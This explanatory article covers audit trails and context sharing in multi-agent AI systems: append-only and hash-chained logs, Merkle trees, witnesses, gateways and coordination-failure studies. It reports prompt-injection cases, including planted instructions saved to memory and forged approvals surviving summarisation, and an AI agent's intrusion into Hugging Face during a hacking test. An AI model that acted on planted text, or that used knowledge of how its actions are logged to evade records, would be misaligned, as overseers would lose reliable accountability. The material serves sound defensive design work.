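# Shared working context and separate audit trails in multi-agent AI systems

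## The two requirements and where they conflict

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work together on one task. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database search or a bank transfer, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. One agent may plan the work while others read documents, write code or check results, often at the same time.

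Agents in such teams do better on many tasks when they can see each other's notes, decisions and history. The people responsible for the team need a record of what each agent did, kept where no agent can alter it and, on the strictest view, where no agent reads it. Sharing context and protecting the record are each fairly easy alone, but they conflict when the agents want to read the same history that the auditor wants to keep out of their reach.

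### Agents, contexts and records

A language model keeps no memory of a task from one call to the next. At each step it works from its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens (words and fragments of words) included when the model produces output. If a fact is missing from the context at some step, the model has to act without it, even if files elsewhere contain it.

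The harness is the software that fills the context. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls. This code reads the model's tool request, runs the tool, formats the result and assembles the next prompt. It also moves information among four stores. The working context is the prompt and the model server's cached processing of it. Session history is the full transcript of one run, kept outside the prompt. Persistent memory lasts across runs, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files or web pages. When the working context grows too long, the harness compacts it by replacing older turns with a short summary or placeholder, while the full text stays in the session history.

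Orchestration is the work of dividing a task among agents and coordinating them. Its basic operation is delegation, in which one agent hands another a task with some of its own context and permissions. The receiving agent starts with only what the sender passed on. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes how early multi-agent frameworks gave each agent its own memory and let the agents exchange messages, which often led to redundancy, fragmented context and heavy communication as teams grew. Later designs added a shared working context, a common document, database or "blackboard" that several agents read and write during a task. A pool of messages can serve the same purpose (*Always-On Agents*, 2026).

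Shared stores created new problems. Hu and colleagues list clutter, agents competing to write, and a lack of access rules. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) names four failures, including "provenance collapse". Provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of information and what sources they used.

A trace is the step-by-step history of one run. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, for example, the trace is a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which a user can reconstruct the whole run, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. Developers read traces to find bugs. An audit trail may contain exactly the same entries, but its reader was not there and wants to establish what happened and who was responsible. The glossary entry *audit trail*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a chronological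 record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation from beginning to end. This standard is demanding for agents, because a list of payments would not meet it if nobody could work out from it what the paying agent had in its context.

### What "external" can mean

People who ask for an external audit trail may want different things, and a system can provide one but not another.

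Write isolation is the rule that agents cannot alter or delete audit records. Shah and Kathrotia adopt it because audit records would be unsafe in the other stores. An agent can modify the environment and persistent memory, and rolling a run back to an earlier state cuts off part of the session history. Their harness therefore writes each record to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, in a store that the agent cannot modify. A hash chain, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, makes later edits detectable. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a variant in which only a supervising "meta-agent" writes to the log, adding exactly one entry for each of its decisions on whether to change the system's state.

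Read isolation is the rule that audit records never return to the agents' contexts. *AISAC* (Bhattacharya and Som, 2025) describes the clearest example, a multi-agent assistant for scientists at Argonne National Laboratory. Users can inspect the complete trace of a session, which is "visible and auditable but not reinjected into agent prompts". The assistant withholds stored history from its agents by default to avoid hidden coupling between tasks and uncontrolled growth of the context.

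Security is another reason to keep agents from reading the audit trail. The record of a run includes text from web pages, emails and invoices, and an attacker may have planted instructions in that text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites. An audit trail that agents can read gives such text another way to reach them. It may also let an agent learn which of its actions are recorded.

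Separate storage means keeping the audit trail on different equipment from the working data, or at least in a different component. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* recommends it as an enhancement of control AU-9, so that an intruder who compromises the audited system does not thereby compromise the records. Separate storage also helps protect the records when a system fails. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran the harness, the session log and the sandbox (the environment in which agent-written code runs) in a single container. When a container failed, the log was lost, so Anthropic's engineers moved the log out of the container.

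Separate storage and write isolation are independent properties. A remote database is separate from the agents' notes, but an agent with the administrator's password can still rewrite it. Permissions alone can protect a table from edits, even when it is in the same database as the notes.

AU-9 itself covers both reading and writing, since it calls for protection against unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Another enhancement lets an organisation give chosen privileged users read-only access, which limits the damage they can do, such as deleting records to hide malicious activity. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies the control to language-model agents. Under that application, an organisation could authorise an agent to read the trail and still comply, because AU-9 covers only unauthorised access, so read isolation without exceptions is stricter than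 AU-9.

"Separate audit trails" can also mean that each agent has its own trail. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the current documentation for its service, describes agents that share a sandbox, a filesystem and a set of credentials, but each have their own conversation history and stream of events. Keeping these records separate does not by itself determine whether an agent can read or edit any of them.

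None of these arrangements puts the trail outside the harness. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, either for this reason or for one other. No agent had tampered with anything, so write isolation would have made no difference. Shah and Kathrotia's design has the same limit, since they assume an honest harness and exclude an operator who can rewrite the store.

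### Which way information may flow

Hu and colleagues write an agent's choice of action as

$$a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i, m_t^i, Q).$$

At step $t$, agent $i$ chooses action $a_t$ based on what it observes ($o$), what it retrieves from memory ($m$) and its task ($Q$). The observation can include shared notes and other agents' contributions. Let $W$ be the team's shared working store and $A$ the audit trail. Two agents cooperate through $W$ when something agent 1 writes there appears in agent 2's $o$ or $m$. Write isolation means that no agent's action changes an existing entry in $A$. Read isolation means that nothing retrieved from $A$ appears in any agent's $o$ or $m$.

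Under full separation, data moves from the agents to the audit trail $A$ but never back. To cooperate, agents need a store they can read from and write to. A system can meet both requirements as long as the shared working context $W$ and $A$ are different stores.

| Flow | Write isolation | Read isolation | Separate storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness adds an agent's action to the audit trail | permits | permits | permits |
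| An agent edits or deletes an audit record | forbids | no rule | no rule |
| The harness puts an audit record into an agent's context | permits | forbids | permits |
| One agent's note reaches another through a working store | permits | permits, if the store is not the audit trail | permits |
| Audit records and working notes share one store | permits | permits, if agents can read only the notes | forbids |

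Write isolation alone therefore doesn't prevent sharing, because a log that every agent can read in full and none can edit satisfies it. Anthropic's service comes close to this arrangement. The session is an append-only log, stored outside the context window, that serves as both the record and the working history. The getEvents() function fetches parts of this log, which the harness can rearrange before they enter the context.

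Read isolation is harder to define, because the same information can exist in two places. The workable definition covers only the stored record in $A$ and any route out of it, so a second agent may read a note in $W$ even if the harness has stored another copy in $A$. If read isolation applied to the information itself, a complete audit trail would rule out all cooperation, since it would contain everything the agents ever told each other. AISAC follows the narrower definition in practice. Its agents must state a reason with every tool call, and that reason goes into the trace but also stays in the conversation, where the agent sees it at later steps.

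Even with read isolation, the audit trail can influence the agents. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to use the transfer records for enforcement, for example to count how often an agent has used a single approval. If the harness blocks an action because of that count, no audit record enters the agent's context, but the agent can infer something about the record's contents from the refusal. An auditor who reads the trail and then changes the agents' instructions also passes information back to them, and an audit that could never lead to such changes would have little use. Read isolation can sensibly forbid only an automatic route by which the text of the record reaches an agent's context.

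Keeping two copies resolves the conflict only while the agents share selected items, such as a decision, a file or a list of open questions. If they share the whole history, as some developers argue they should, $W$ contains nearly everything in $A$. The agents still can't edit the audit trail or read it directly, but most of the reasons for stopping them from reading it no longer apply. Their contexts grow as much as if they read the trail itself, and any planted instructions reach them again through the copy. The designer then has to limit what the agents share or accept that they are in effect reading their own audit record.

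Vendors nonetheless offer both. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* advertises specialist agents that work on a shared filesystem and contribute to the lead agent's context, and a view of which agent did what, in what order and why. Designers have tried four broad approaches: a protected record beside a shared workspace, a single log for both purposes, shared memory with provenance and access rules attached, and records that people can join across hand-offs.

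### An invented payment

The following case is invented, and all its details are fictional.

1. A user allows a team of agents to make payments of up to 20,000 euros, to approved suppliers only. The harness copies this instruction to the top of the team's shared notes.
2. A research agent reads an invoice for 18,400 euros from a supplier that is not on the approved list. It writes the supplier's name and the amount into the notes.
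3. The notes grow long, and the harness has a model summarise them. The summary keeps the limit of 20,000 euros and drops the words "approved suppliers only".
4. A payment agent receives the summary as its context. It finds that 18,400 is less than 20,000 and pays.

The auditor must find the step at which the condition was lost. Because the payment is the visible mistake, a log of tool calls alone would point to the payment agent, even though that agent followed every condition it could see. To trace the loss to step 3, the auditor needs the notes as they stood before the summary, the summary itself, and the context the payment agent actually received. Such a loss is realistic. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on the ConPACT suite in which compaction kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set.

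Write isolation matters here because it stops either agent from changing the evidence afterwards. Separate trails for each agent would be of limited help, because the research agent's trail ends with an accurate note and the payment agent's trail begins with a faulty summary. The condition was lost between the two, in a step the harness carried out, so neither trail shows the loss unless the harness also records its work.

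More awkwardly, read isolation can keep information from the agent that needs it. If the audit trail was complete, it still contained the user's full instruction at the moment of payment, including the three missing words, but the rule that protects the trail kept the payment agent from reading them. A second copy of the instruction, placed in that agent's context and exempt from summarising, would have prevented the payment without opening the trail. In the tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, extracting constraints and pinning them in this way preserved most of them. But pinning works only for conditions that a person or a program has recognised in advance as worth keeping. The argument for letting agents read the full history is that it also gives them the details nobody thought to copy.

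## How an external audit trail is recorded and protected

An external audit trail gets its entries after an agent requests an action and before other software carries it out. In the invented case, this is after the payment agent asks to transfer 18,400 euros and before any money moves.

### From request to stored record

Either the harness or a gateway can record the audit trail. A gateway is a separate program that every tool call must pass through. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway called AEGIS, which two of them helped to build. AEGIS extracts the text in a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a human reviewer. Each record contains the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. AEGIS also records blocked and held calls, so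 an auditor can see what an agent attempted as well as what it did.

*Governed MCP* (2026) places a similar gateway in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each call must pass six checks, starting with its format and the agent's trust level and ending with the deployment's own rules. The gateway records every decision, including a refusal at the first check.

Many systems come close to letting an agent keep its own log. Most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), which recommends giving write access only to the software that runs the agent. Even with no attacker, an agent's account of its own work is also model output and can be wrong in the same way as the work.

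*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares a ship's or aircraft's logbook, which the crew writes, with a sealed flight recorder. The crew may keep the logbook honestly and carefully, but a reader has to trust them. A record from the operator's own harness is like the logbook, because the operator controls the harness. *aiAuthZ* (2026) partly addresses this problem by moving the recorder to a different machine, so that the agent's machine holds neither the keys nor the policies.

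A recorder's position also determines what it can capture. *NovaFabric* (2026) aims to capture what crossed the network, regardless of what the agent framework logged. Such a recorder would have caught the SWE-agent replies that the harness rejected and never saved, since they came over the network from the model's vendor. But it would miss work the harness does internally, such as cutting old turns from a context.

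A usable record needs more than a tool name and a time. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, define eight fields for each action, which would look like this for the invented payment:

| Field | Contents | In the invented payment |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Transfer 18,400 euros to the supplier |
| Policy evaluation | The rules applied, their verdicts and the policy version | Amount below 20,000 euros: allow |
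| Human approval | Who approved, what they saw, and when | None |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the tool | The request to the bank |
| Effects | The result, the change made, or the error | The bank's confirmation |
| Context provenance | Sources and earlier outputs used, with fingerprints | The faulty summary |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent, tool and add-on versions | The version of the payment tool |
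| Delegation provenance | The requesting agent, a link to its record, and the authority it passed on | The hand-off to the payment agent |

The sixth field, a fingerprint of the summary, matters most in this case. An auditor can use it to confirm that a copy of the summary is genuine, but nobody can recover the summary from it, so someone must also keep the text.

Designers disagree about whether to record the model's reasons. AWS's customer guidance, *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, includes the "decision rationale" among its standard fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the model's reasoning. They argue that it varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that the model's vendor may forbid customers to log it.

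### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good one, such as SHA-256, changing a single letter produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. A hash chain applies the function to each record together with the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the content of record $i$, $h_i$ is its fingerprint, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every record up to that point.

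Suppose the audit trail for the invented payment has five records. Someone who wants to blame the payment agent edits record 3, the harness's summary, to restore the omitted words "approved suppliers only". The agent now appears to have ignored a condition it never saw. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Stored fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the edit |
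|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's instruction | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | The research agent's note | b730 | b730 |
| 3 | The summary, now altered | 91fa | d06b |
| 4 | The payment request | 2e85 | 7a19 |
| 5 | The bank's confirmation | c3d4 | 05fe |

An auditor recalculates the chain from the start. Records 1 and 2 match, but record 3 gives d06b where the log has 91fa, so the auditor knows something changed there. If the editor had also replaced 91fa with d06b, record 3 would pass, but record 4 would fail because its fingerprint depends on record 3's.

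To hide the edit, the editor has to replace the fingerprints of records 3, 4 and 5, which is possible because anyone can run the hash function. The rewritten log passes every check, and only someone who saved the old final fingerprint, c3d4, can tell that it isn't the original. In *aiAuthZ*, someone with enough privileges to rewrite the whole table can also do so undetected unless the operator has stored the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

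### Merkle trees, signatures and witnesses

Checking one record in a chain means recalculating the chain, which requires the other records or at least their fingerprints. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The recorder takes the fingerprints of a batch of records, combines them in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. For four records with fingerprints $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the root is

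$$M = H(H(a,b),\,H(c,d)).$$

To prove that the third record belongs to the batch, the operator shows the auditor that record, $d$ and $H(a,b)$. The auditor calculates $c$ from the record, combines it with the other two values and compares the result with the root. The number of extra fingerprints grows only with the logarithm of the batch size, so a batch of 100 records needs at most seven and a batch of a million needs at most twenty.

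Bindschaedler and colleagues limit what auditors see by having the recorder encrypt the content of each record under its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can then receive only the keys for those three. This limit depends on a cooperative audit, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every record in it.

A digital signature also identifies the writer. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't convincingly rewrite the chain, but an operator who holds the key still can. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed chain. The check detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments. It did not detect the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded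 how long the chain should be.

A witness supplies that missing number. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Brian Kuan, who wrote the open-source logging package halo-record, describes the witness as a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. In the example, the witness holds the number 5 and the fingerprint c3d4. If the operator later presents three records, the count is wrong. If the operator presents nine and the fifth has the fingerprint 05fe instead of c3d4, someone has rewritten the early part of the log.

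The witness works only if it is independent. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) stores the chain's length and latest fingerprint in a separate file on the same machine. This detects a shortened database as long as the file survives, but an intruder who controls the machine can change both the database and the file.

A witness can also expose an operator who shows different versions of the log to different auditors. A chain alone cannot reveal this, because each version is consistent by itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the witness and publish their fingerprints on it. In their test, this exposed all ten forked logs, while every configuration without the witness missed all ten.

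Bindschaedler and colleagues reserve the blockchain for organisations that have no intermediary they both trust. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Parties that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a transparency log, which is a public append-only register. At the fees they assumed, publishing one fingerprint per 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of records would be unprotected at any moment. Cutting that to 10 seconds would raise the cost on the secondary network to about $23 per 100,000 events.

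### Records that never entered the log

All these methods protect a record only once it exists. Suppose the recorder in the invented case had skipped the summary and stored only the other four entries. The chain would be valid, the signatures would be genuine, and the witness's count of 4 would be correct. A witness can therefore help catch the removal of records it has already counted, but not the omission of records that were never stored.

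Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and list completeness as a non-goal for their recorder. The recorder misses any action that bypasses the gateway. An intruder who takes over the recorder's machine can also add false entries with valid fingerprints, so the system protects only what it recorded before the takeover.

Finding an omission from the log requires a second record of the same events. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a test that would compare the log with the calls that outside services received while testers restarted the gateway and interrupted its services. Any difference would count as a defect. The comparison would work for a bank transfer, which leaves a record at the bank, but not for a step that happens entirely inside the harness. Another proposal is for a secure chip to attest that the gateway is running a known, unmodified program. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave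 this to future work and expect it to make bypassing the recorder harder, though not impossible.

### What an auditor can decide from the record

A complete and unaltered log can still be useless if it contains the wrong things. Nian and colleagues derive their requirements from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma).$$

The action $s$ in context $c$ either complied with the policy or did not (the verdict $\nu$), the component or chain of components $r$ was responsible, and the protection $\sigma$ supports the evidence. Each of these five parts needs its own property, or "dimension", of auditability.

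- **Action recoverability** concerns what happened. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields that survive for each. A log that notes every database call but omits the queries scores 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.
- **Lifecycle coverage** concerns the context, including retries, approvals and hand-offs. If a policy check blocked an agent's first email and a person approved its second, a log of the second email alone would hide the fact that there had been a problem.
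- **Policy checkability** means that a program can work out from the record whether the action complied.
- **Responsibility attribution** requires the chain from the component that acted back to the person who made the request.
- **Evidence integrity** has four levels: no protection (0), append-only (1), hash-chained (2) and signed (3).

The integrity scale has no level for an outside witness. The signed chain in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* would reach level 3, even though its test missed deletions from the end of the chain.

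A small theorem in *Auditable Agents* gives policy checkability a sharp edge. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to decide a policy $\pi$. If even one of them is missing from every record that bears on the policy, then

$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot,$$

which means that the policy is undecidable from the log $\mathcal{L}$. The proof is short, since a decision needs every field in $F_\pi$ and one is absent. Nian and colleagues do not call it a deep result, but it has a practical consequence for the invented payment. To decide whether the agents paid only approved suppliers, an auditor needs the supplier's identity and its status on the list at the time. If the designer left the status out of the record format, a million further log entries would not help. The theorem covers rules that a program can check. A rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer" is harder,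 because people may disagree about what it requires even when the log is complete.

### The evidence so far

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements, all made with their own group's tools. A scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

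However, the scan is weak evidence about audit trails, because a tool can accept dangerous input and still log it accurately. The scanner also raises many false alarms. When a later version examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 raw findings as probably false. In the original scan of six projects, only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence class.

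AEGIS, which checks calls against a policy and records them, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, including the trip to the gateway and the policy check. That is short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically needs to respond. The delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds for 1% of calls. AEGIS also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set before they had any effect, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It signs and chains its records, but they identify only the component that made the call and its session, not the full chain of agents behind the request.

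Writing the record accounts for very little of that delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per event for their full system, compared with 20 for plain logging, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes. *Governed MCP* reports 0.73 microseconds for its audit record. Overhead is therefore a poor reason to leave out tamper protection, at least on a single machine. Most of the Flight Recorder tests used artificial workloads, and only 38 events came from real SWE-agent runs.

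Bindschaedler and colleagues also altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the change to the last record each time, because their design stores a record's fingerprint only in the next record. Adding Merkle roots caught all ten.

The same study shows why separate fields are worth the extra storage. A text search for policy checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the structured field returned just that one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the questions, so the advantage may be smaller for real investigators.

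The third set of measurements in *Auditable Agents* covers cases where logs are missing. Its method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to slightly bias each agent's choice of words, so an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, attribution fell to 21–24%, while the comparison methods reached at most about 4%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, so 21–24% is impressive only if the score is stricter than simple accuracy. The method must also be set up before the run, and it cannot show whether an action complied with a policy or repair an altered record.

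Nian and colleagues have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of what such an audit would involve.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running an internal test of the agent's hacking abilities. Hugging Face's investigators recovered 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

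The investigators did not have the agent's full record. They retrieved some of its logs from an outside machine it had used and matched them with logs from their own platform, according to the company's summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Their count of 17,613 actions therefore covers only those they could recover. Without an independent count of the agent's actions, the investigators could not tell from the recovered logs how many actions were missing.

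Even the partial record was too long for people to read. Help Net Security calculates that reading it at one action per minute would take someone twelve days without a break. The company instead gave the log to AI analysis agents, which did in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process real attack commands, so the investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

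The incident complicates the idea of an audit trail that no agent reads, because auditors of large agent systems will need AI to read the logs. These AI analysts may be exposed to the same planted text that makes the logs risky for working agents. A designer can still separate the analysts from the working agents by giving the analysts no power to act and no way to put text into the working agents' contexts.

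### Reasons to keep working agents from reading the trail

*Compaction Laundering* (2026) gives experimental evidence that planted instructions are a danger to coding agents. The experiment used long transcripts in which a fetched document contained a forged approval from the user. When a model summarised the transcript, the summary attributed the approval to the real user in nearly every run. An agent that reads such a summary mistakes an outsider's text for its user's approval.

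Yet the agents acted on the planted text in only 1 of 50 runs, across several kinds of forgery and two models. Each transcript also contained the agent's own earlier doubts about the material and its refusal to proceed, and those doubts survived the summary. The transcripts were working histories, not audit trails, but a full audit trail would contain the same text. The result supports keeping untrusted text away from agents, but it is also a reason to let them see past warnings, which strict read isolation would hide.

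Privacy justifies limiting which agents can read which records, though not banning an agent from reading its own user's instruction. An agent that reads a customer's details in the log may repeat them in an email to somebody else. AWS advises removing personal data before it reaches the log, since every later reading becomes a data protection concern. But removing too much can make a policy impossible to check, for example if the payment record lacks the supplier's name. *aiAuthZ* partly resolves this conflict by encrypting sensitive content and erasing it after a set period. The chain stays verifiable because it covers only fingerprints and decisions.

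The audit trail's length is a practical objection to putting it in an agent's context. Bhattacharya and Som gave uncontrolled context growth as one reason for AISAC's separation. This is an engineering judgement, but a rough calculation supports it. At 512 bytes per event, a trail of 17,600 actions would take up about nine megabytes, or roughly two million tokens at four characters each. But the objection applies only to loading the whole trail. The Flight Recorder searches that returned a single relevant record suggest that an agent could look up one entry without loading much text.

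A context full of failed attempts could also make an agent more likely to fail again, because a language model continues the text it receives. An audit trail deliberately keeps every failed attempt, whereas a working context can drop those that no longer matter. This argument is an inference from how language models work. Testing it on audit trails would require running the same agent on the same task with and without its earlier errors in view, and counting the mistakes in each case. Hiding the errors could also cause mistakes, since an agent that cannot see a failed attempt may repeat it.

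## What agents lose when they do not share context

If working agents are not allowed to read the audit trail, they have to learn about each other's work some other way. Developers use messages, the sending agent's whole trace, shared files or a shared memory store. Each gives the receiving agent a different view of what happened before.

### Four ways to share context

An agent that sends a message has to condense a long history into a short account and guess which details will matter later to the receiver. In the invented case, the research agent might send the supplier's name and the amount but leave out that it never checked the approved list. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this loss a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A single agent avoids it by keeping everything in one history.

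A harness can pass on the sender's whole trace, so the sender doesn't have to choose what to include. It either puts the trace into the receiver's context or saves it as a log file that the receiver can open. *AgentBaton* (2026) compares the two methods for hand-offs between a cheap model and a stronger one. When the stronger model took over, it was generally at least as accurate with the log file, and usually cheaper to run. When the cheap model took over from two of the three strong models tested, it mostly did better with the history already in its context.

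Shared files let an agent see the results of another agent's work. For example, a programming agent can open a module that another agent has just written, but the file rarely records which alternatives the other agent rejected.

A common memory store can also hold decisions and partial results, but an entry helps only an agent that looks for it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the agents did not know that other agents existed, and the instructions described each agent's store as its own. The agents succeeded jointly when the store was in fact shared, but never when it was private with the same interface. An ordinary instruction about the workspace also affected whether agents looked at the store again after a partner had written to it. That instruction alone reduced the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 50 of 50 simulated worlds to 1 of 50.

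### The argument for sharing full traces

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues that agents should pass on all their context. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a lead agent that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It delegates the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two mismatched pieces.

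Yan recommends sharing full traces with subagents instead of individual messages. He argues that copying the user's request to both subagents is not enough, because in a real product the request is usually part of a long conversation, and the lead agent has probably made several tool calls before dividing the work. Any detail from the conversation or the tool calls could change how a subagent should read its task.

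Even full traces of the earlier work don't help if the two subagents run at the same time, because neither can see what the other is doing. Both may understand the task and still produce a bird and a background in different visual styles. Yan's second principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that draws the bird in pixel art has in effect chosen pixel art for the whole game. It may never have put that choice into words, in which case it could not have included it in a message.

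Yan concluded that developers should default to a single agent that works through the task in sequence, adding another model to compress the history if it grows too long. He pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whose subagents at the time usually answered questions rather than writing code. His essay relies on Cognition's experience and an invented example, and it includes no measurements.

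One day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a successful team of agents. A lead agent plans the research and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel, each in its own context, and send back condensed findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched them slowly in sequence and failed.

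Some of that gain probably came from using more tokens. The company's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about 4 times for single agents. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain is therefore poor evidence that separate contexts are better when token use is equal.

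Anthropic's engineers also ran into the problem Yan describes. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. More detailed instructions helped, as did letting subagents save their output as files and return a reference, so the lead agent didn't have to relay the output and risk distorting it.

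The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic considered teams a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and noted that most coding has fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does. Agents that duplicate a search waste money, but the program itself can break if they make incompatible edits.

### How often poor coordination causes failures

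In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 150 traces closely to build MAST, a list of 14 types of failure, then applied it to 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% of the failures, and for 36.9% in a subset of 210 traces. The rest came from system design or poor checking of the work.

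The estimate that missing context causes about a third of failures is probably too high, because agents can also misread or ignore information they have received. The study used older models, and a count of failures cannot show whether a single agent would have done better.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents working together with one agent working alone on 652 programming tasks. The two agents added different features to the same program in separate workspaces and could communicate only by message. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

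Switching the messages off made no statistically significant difference to success, although agents had spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, in which both agents change the same lines. The conflict rate was 29.4% when the first message included a plan and 51.5% when it didn't. But in one failed run, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit and never discussed which parameter values their code should use, the kind of unstated decision Yan had warned about.

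More sharing would have fixed only some of these failures. The researchers read 50 failed runs. The most common cause of failure, at 42%, was that one agent had clearly explained its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. A shared workspace might have helped in those cases, because the agent's partner could have opened the file and checked.

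### Single agents, isolated teams and communicating teams

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison, with 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Agents in the isolated teams worked alone, and the system joined their answers. In the teams with a lead agent, the others reported to the lead over several rounds. The last two columns show the change relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% in financial analysis means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

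| Task | Single agent's success rate | Isolated team | Team with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The team with a lead agent beat the isolated team on five of the six tasks, so communication usually recovered some of the performance lost when agents worked in isolation. The team with a lead agent clearly beat the single agent only in financial analysis. Teams whose agents wrote directly to one another did slightly better than a single agent on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Across all tasks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

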